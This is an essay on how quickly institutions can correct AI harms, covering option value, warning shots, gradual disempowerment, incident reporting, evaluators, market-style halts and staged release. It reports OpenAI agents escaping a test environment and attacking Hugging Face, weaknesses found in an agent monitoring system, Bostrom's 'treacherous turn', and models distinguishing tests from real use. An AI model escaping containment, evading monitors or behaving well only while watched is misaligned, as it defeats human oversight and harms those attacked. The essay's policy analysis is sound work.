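In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to put a value on keeping a decision open. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest. Clearing it for farmland is irreversible, but an owner who waits can still clear it later. If the owner might learn in the meantime how valuable the forest is, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

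Suppose an AI technology yields 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and causes a permanent loss of 150. Deploying it now is worth

10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5

If everyone waits one period and learns whether the technology is dangerous, they can deploy it only if it is safe:

0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is better by 4, which is the quasi-option value. People give up the first 10 but avoid the loss of 150.

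Now suppose they can stop the harm after one period at a cost of 30. Deploying at once is then worth

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 30) = 16

so they should deploy. If only deployment teaches anything, they should deploy too, even if they can't stop the harm. After waiting, they would know no more than before, and deploying would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. They would do better to give up the technology, so waiting is worth 0.

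| Assumption | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the danger, and nobody can stop the harm | 5 | 9 |
| Waiting reveals the danger, and people can stop the harm for 30 | 16 | 9 |
| Only deployment reveals the danger, and nobody can stop the harm | 5 | 0 |

Sunstein's option is valuable under the assumptions in the top row. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is closest to the middle row, because they expect people to have time to notice and stop most harms. The bottom row is hard for everybody, because people can discover the danger only by risking the harm.

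Economists disagree about whether people can learn about AI's harms without using it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Joshua Gans's argument that some harms, such as whether AI will replace workers, are hard to assess without real use, so slowing adoption makes little sense if people can undo a deployment that goes badly. Gans (2024) contrasts this with earlier work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that uncertainty about the harms can shrink while people wait. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) finds that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up over time. It also finds that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

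A correction isn't certain to arrive in time. If the chance that it does is q, deploying now in the example is worth

5 + 11q

which exceeds 9 when q is above 36%. So an optimist about courts, science and the rest doesn't have to think they are very reliable. But if the possible loss is 1,500 instead of 150, they have to succeed more than 95% of the time. This is why someone can trust after-the-fact correction for data leaks and reject it for engineered pandemics without being inconsistent.

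The same example can include the fear of sticky statutes. Suppose a government bans the technology for one period but might never lift the ban. If the chance of a permanent ban is above 44%, waiting is worth less than 5, and deploying now is better. But with the loss of 1,500, deploying now is worth −130, which is worse than even a permanent ban.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues against regulation on the grounds that waiting also has option value, since a government that holds back can still regulate later, when it knows more. But the government loses that option if the damage becomes irreversible while it waits. Rinehart also says that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention, but detection helps only if people have time to act on what they detect.

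#### Deploying a little

People can also deploy a technology on a small scale first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses this choice for companies adopting AI. A pilot costs a limited amount and teaches a company things about itself that it wouldn't learn by waiting.

In the example, suppose a pilot runs at a tenth of full scale and reliably reveals the danger. It yields 1, and if the technology is dangerous, the loss is only 15. The plan is worth

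0.9 × (1 + 10) + 0.1 × (1 − 15) = 8.5

which is much better than 5 or 0 when only deployment teaches anything. But if even a small deployment can cause the whole loss of 150, the pilot is worth −5. It carries the same risk as full deployment and earns less. Pilots therefore suit customer service chatbots. They don't suit releases of dangerous weights, since one download is enough to let the weights spread.

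*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by deployment with learning by waiting. In its model, a developer can scale a technology up but not down, and cares less than society does about harm to others. The paper proves that the best safeguard against the worst case is a cap on how fast the developer can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator doesn't need to know everything the developer knows. A developer that goes slower than the cap has a reason to fear bad news, and its caution benefits everyone else. The cap is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the proof assumes that the regulator can measure and limit a technology's scale, which is easier if scale means the number of users than if it means whatever makes a model dangerous.

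Option value may also matter less than the basic question of how much is at stake. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but that ordinary disputes about the forests' value mattered considerably more. Similarly, in the AI example, delaying by one period is worth 4, while raising the possible loss from 150 to 1,500 lowers the value of deploying now by 135.

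### Will a smaller accident come first?

Many people who accept that humanity couldn't learn from its own extinction still expect a smaller accident to frighten everybody into action first. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe and that chance alone decides their order. The first serious accident is then a catastrophe one time in eleven. If governments need three warnings before they act, the chance that at least one of those three accidents is a catastrophe is

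1 − (10/11)³ = 25%

The real odds could be better, because early AI systems are weaker and should cause smaller accidents. They could also be worse, because a system might give no warning. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and stops behaving well once they no longer can. There is no proof that any present system plans like this, but some models can already tell tests from real use.

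Someone also has to understand the warning and pass it on. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut off the emergency cooling water, but they noticed the mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that it could happen at other plants, but the company didn't pass the warning on to them. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and about half the core melted. Lasting reforms came only after that accident, and the United States hasn't had another one like it.

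The example of biology is less encouraging. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a lethal mousepox virus. Bostrom notes that it killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and that the work soon appeared in the open scientific literature. The case started a long debate about dangerous research, and the US government set up an advisory board. Yet in 2011, when two teams announced that they had deliberately made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, officials still had no settled way to decide whether such work should go ahead.

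Near misses can even make people less careful. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't, apparently because they took the near miss as evidence that the danger was small.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. If California's complaint is right, the warning from an incident in June didn't prevent the later attack on Hugging Face. The company paused more of its work after the escape in September than after the attack, so its response did grow with each warning. But the stronger response depended on the company's own decisions, and Congress still hadn't passed a law by early December.

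Warnings are likely for harms that start small and are visible, such as attacks by AI agents. A warning may not come before an engineered pandemic, because an attacker would try to hide the preparations. Even after a clear warning, courts and legislatures would still face their usual delays.

### Could AI weaken the mechanisms themselves?

All of this assumes that courts, scientists, voters and customers will be as able to correct harms in ten years as they are now. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could slowly take this ability away even if no system rebels and no single disaster occurs. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work, they would need people less. Citizens would keep their votes and legal rights, but governments and companies could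 ignore them with fewer consequences.

Kulveit and colleagues think losses in one area would cause losses in others. A company that makes its money without workers can spend it on lobbying for weaker labour laws, and a government that gets its taxes from that company has less reason to resist. AI-written news and entertainment could make the change seem normal. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it, since a firm that refuses to automate loses business to firms that automate.

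California's reliance on AI investment and the weaker bargaining position of Google's employees are already small signs of this. A strike by people whose work AI can do would put little pressure on an employer. Scientists who already need developers' data may come to depend on the same companies' models to analyse it. But California still sued OpenAI, and the industry's candidates lost in November 2026 despite its money.

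Persuasion affects public opinion more directly. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with AI models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could use it to defend itself against criticism. But AI can also persuade people of the truth. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

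AI could also strengthen the other mechanisms. It can help a poor plaintiff search a million pages of discovery, or help a scientist spot a disease cluster years earlier. Whether this makes up for the loss of bargaining power depends largely on who controls the models. If a few companies do, critics would need those companies' products to investigate them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting AI to a few companies, though sharing the most dangerous models widely would make misuse harder to stop.

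Another reply is that people can have power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, who include their children and who expect to retire one day, and that this would not be true in a society that needed hardly anyone's work.

Countries that live off oil are a rough test of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its people, because they can raise money without taxing most people's work. Many of them are dictatorships. Norway has remained a democracy with strong courts and a generous welfare state, but it was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Its example suggests that institutions can survive a government no longer depending on its people if they are strong beforehand. It gives much less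 hope of rebuilding them afterwards, because the courts and voters needed to do so would already have lost much of their power.

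## What would shorten the delay?

For some AI harms, courts, scientists and voters can act in time only if somebody has prepared beforehand. Reforms can shorten any stage of a correction, but they help most when they shorten the slowest one. In the spreading fraud example, the correction came 27 days late even with instant detection. Faster action also risks more false alarms, which vary enormously in how much harm they do.

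The table shows where the main reforms stood in early December 2026.

| Stage | Already law | Voluntary | Only an idea or a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Incident reports and whistleblower protection in the EU and California | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Compulsory reports of near misses, routine analysis of users' complaints |
| Attribution | EU duty to analyse the causes of serious incidents | Investigations by METR and Redwood | An independent investigation agency, rules on which logs to keep |
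| Decision | Interim relief | Developers' own pauses | Fast-track courts for AI cases, automatic halts |
| Enforcement and repair | EU fines and recalls, Illinois audits from 2028 | Staged release, withdrawal by the developer | A US power to suspend models |

### Compulsory incident reports

Reporting laws make a developer tell the government about incidents that outsiders might never notice. California has had one since January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has passed a law with a 72-hour limit for most incidents, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence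 Safety Measures Act*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties start a year later.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over.

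These deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended that its agents had carried it out, and announced this the next day, so a five-day deadline would have saved no time.

GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) reports that California officials said the attack fell below the state law's threshold for compulsory reporting. One of the law's tests for a critical incident is whether a loss of control caused death or injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI did notify the EU, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a Lawfare essay, warns that the EU's rules may not cover future incidents.

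GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. If OpenAI noticed at the time that its agents had reached Australian government websites in June, as California alleges, regulators could have learned of it under a near-miss rule weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. The system has collected more than two million reports. Nobody knows how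 many crashes they prevented, because flying has also become safer for other reasons. GovAI proposes testing a similar "safe harbor" for AI developers that report early and candidly.

One unnecessary report takes a few hours' work, but thousands of them could make the important ones hard to find. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses combining compulsory reporting of incidents above a threshold with voluntary reporting of the rest. That would limit the burden, but companies could still keep quiet about near misses.

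Someone also has to make sense of the incident reports. In November 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Brussels had received reports but had no overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said her officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

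### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Employees may know about a danger that their company hasn't reported. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that California's law requires an anonymous channel for their warnings and forbids retaliation. Once an employee has shown a violation, the company must prove it had legitimate, independent reasons for its actions. A court order protecting the employee also stays in force during an appeal. The European Commission opened a confidential channel for AI whistleblowers in November 2025, and protection against retaliation followed in August 2026.

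These laws may not protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. California's law protects warnings to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't list private evaluators. Adding them would make it easier to report a danger, but also easier to leak trade secrets over a mistaken suspicion.

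Developers have started giving some evaluators internal access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk staff. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

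A smaller trial at OpenAI suggests that this kind of access helps. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks from 21 July 2026, and the two found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The trial started a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so it can't show whether embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack.

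All of this is voluntary, and evaluators may also depend on the company they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture for its evaluations and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer.

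Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But finding a problem at a bank doesn't guarantee that the bank will fix it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. An evaluator who can only publish findings has even less power to make a company act, though for the same reason a mistaken finding does little damage.

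### Reading users' complaints

Regulators could also look for harms in what people write online. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this with 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on 1,000 Reddit forums. They used a Google AI model to pick out about 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harm or distress from AI. The model summarised these posts, grouped their topics into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones, and assigned each post to one or more categories.

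Because the categories came from the posts, they included problems missing from experts' lists, such as grief over the loss of an AI companion. About 8,500 posts described such grief. Their number jumped in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Rowe and colleagues say their method shortens detection from months to days. They base this on past events they already knew about, so they haven't shown that the method would have detected those events at the time, or how many false alarms it would have raised.

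Their check of the filter also probably overstates the share of relevant posts it caught. Two researchers examined 50 posts the filter had accepted and 50 it had rejected. The results imply that 15 of the accepted posts weren't about AI harm and that one of the rejected posts was. In this sample, the filter had caught 97% of the relevant posts. But in the full collection it rejected up to nine times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 of those rejections was wrong, the filter missed up to 100,000 relevant posts and caught only about 80%. That estimate is very rough because it is based on a single wrongly rejected post.

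Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues didn't systematically test the model in other languages. The method would have helped little with GPT-4o's flattery, which users brought to OpenAI's attention within two days. It could help more when thousands of people have the same problem and each thinks they are the only one. A false alarm does little harm if an analyst only has to read some posts, but it would do much more if complaints triggered a ban automatically, because rivals could then post fake ones.

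### Learning from air accidents

Even when people know that something has gone wrong, the evidence of its cause may have disappeared. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* warns that companies can easily lose or overwrite it before they notice an incident. The EU's Code calls for developers to analyse the root causes of serious incidents and keep what they gather for five years, but its reporting rules don't specify which logs they must record. GovAI proposes specifying these logs and requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases.

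Aviation solved much of this problem decades ago. Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the airlines and the regulator. It can demand evidence, and it aims to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. Litigants can't use its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

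An investigation can produce a warning quickly without making anyone act on it. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Within ten days, Boeing and the US regulator had warned pilots that a faulty sensor could make the plane push its nose down. They let the planes keep flying, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded its planes the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

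CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack within weeks, but they needed OpenAI's permission to see its records. An agency could demand such records. Unlike aviation investigators, AI investigators can also run the system again to see whether it repeats the behaviour, if the developer has kept the model, its inputs and its settings.

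Keeping more records reduces users' privacy, even if nothing goes wrong. In May 2025 the court hearing the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and OpenAI had to keep doing so for more than four months. Logs of agents in a test environment raise far fewer privacy problems, so they would be a sensible place to start.

### Faster courts

Besides granting interim relief, courts can decide some cases much faster if the law gives them a shorter route. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the United States. The law sent any legal challenge straight to a federal appeals court. TikTok sued on 7 May, and the Supreme Court upheld the law 255 days later, on 17 January 2025. That is less than a quarter of the three years a federal lawsuit usually takes to reach trial.

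The judges could work that fast partly because they didn't need a trial to establish the facts. Even so, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that, with only a few days to consider the arguments, he was less certain of his conclusions than he would have liked. A similar route for AI would suit a dispute over whether the government may suspend a model, but not a claim that a chatbot caused someone's depression.

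The fast decision had little immediate effect. Three days after the ruling, Donald Trump became president and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He later extended the delay several times.

### How stock exchanges halt trading

Stock exchanges agree in advance on when to halt trading so that they don't have to decide during a crisis. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, partly because computer programs sold more as prices dropped. A presidential commission recommended automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, and exchanges introduced them in 1988.

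The present American rule, which dates from 2013, compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day. The table shows what would happen if that close were 5,000.

| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 4,350 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the day |

Individual shares have their own limits because of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt under the rules at the time. But a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Under the rules that followed, a large company's share price can usually move only 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at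 that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

The evidence that halts calm markets is mixed. The 7% rule stopped American trading four times in March 2020. On 9 March the S&P 500 closed 7.6% down, barely below the level that triggered the halt, but on 16 March it closed 12% down. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts, but a review by exchanges and trading firms concluded that they had worked as intended and found no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

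China's experience was much worse, and it shows that a badly chosen threshold can add to a panic. In January 2016 the country introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. With so little room between the two limits, traders who feared being locked in had a reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The market closed early on the first day of the new rule and again three days later, within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

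### Why halting AI is harder

A share index is a single public number, widely accepted as a measure of the market. No comparable number measures how dangerous an AI model is. California uses the size of a model's training run to decide whether its law covers the model. That size is easy to define, but it doesn't change when an agent starts attacking somebody.

Restarting is harder too. An exchange can reopen after 15 minutes because traders have had time to read the news and look for buyers. A faulty model will be just as faulty 15 minutes later, so people would have to agree beforehand on what evidence allows it to run again. A false alarm could also cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, whereas most stock trades can wait. And because AI has no central exchange, the government would have to reach every company running a model, and it couldn't stop people who had downloaded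 the weights.

Halts are much more practical within a single developer. An automatic limit on Knight Capital's own orders would have greatly reduced its losses. A market-wide halt wouldn't have helped, because the market hardly moved that morning. Similarly, a developer could build a test environment that shuts down whenever an agent makes an unauthorised connection to the internet. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment on 9 July through an unknown flaw in the software used to fetch program packages. Other accounts date the attack on Hugging Face from 11 July. If both dates are right, a shutdown on 9 July could have prevented the attack two days later, provided that it also covered connections made through that software.

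A false alarm in that system would waste a few hours of testing, so this is one of the least burdensome reforms. It is also the reform that would most clearly have changed the timing in a real case, but no law discussed here requires it.

### The European Commission's new powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the limit is €1.5 billion. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

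The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October the Commission consulted its standing panel of scientists, and in November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the escaped agents. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, says that formal investigations might begin in December or January. That would be about five months or more after the attack on Hugging Face.

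The Commission may not have authority over these incidents, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who says the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If a developer challenges that interpretation in court, a ruling will probably take much longer than the attack did.

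A mistaken recall would be expensive for every European business that uses the model, so some caution makes sense. The Commission could reduce the delay and the risk of error by demanding narrower changes first, such as switching off the model's internet access during the investigation.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must have no financial conflicts, and they check whether the developer is complying with the law and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

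Annual audits are too slow to stop an attack that lasts two and a half days, but they could prevent one by finding a weak test environment beforehand. A company that knows auditors are coming may also fix the weakness sooner. The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more. A false alarm would take up some of the developer's staff time and might damage its reputation.

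### Releasing slowly and taking models back

A staged release gives people time to find a fault while it affects only a few users. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many customers had to repair crashed machines by hand, which took days. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those computers and watched for crashes, it could have limited the damage to about 85,000 of them.

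Staged release works only if somebody tests for the relevant harm. OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o didn't test for flattery, and the company limited the harm by restoring the previous version. Keeping an old version available is therefore a useful precaution, although users' grief over losing GPT-4o shows that withdrawing a model can also hurt people. Staged release has a greater downside when the new version is harmless, because everybody waits for its benefits.

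OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the model ran on computers the company controlled. ChatGPT users send questions to those computers and receive answers, but they never have the model's weights, so everyone loses access once the company stops running it.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can copy them, run them offline and retrain them to remove safeguards, all without the developer. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. An expiry date wouldn't help, because the weights are only numbers and the user chooses the software that runs them.

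Developers can still release weights in stages, starting with smaller, weaker models. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November, and looked for misuse before releasing the largest. Each release was permanent, but OpenAI could have stopped before the next one. Giving the full weights only to trusted people is much riskier. Meta did this with LLaMA, and the weights leaked after about a week.
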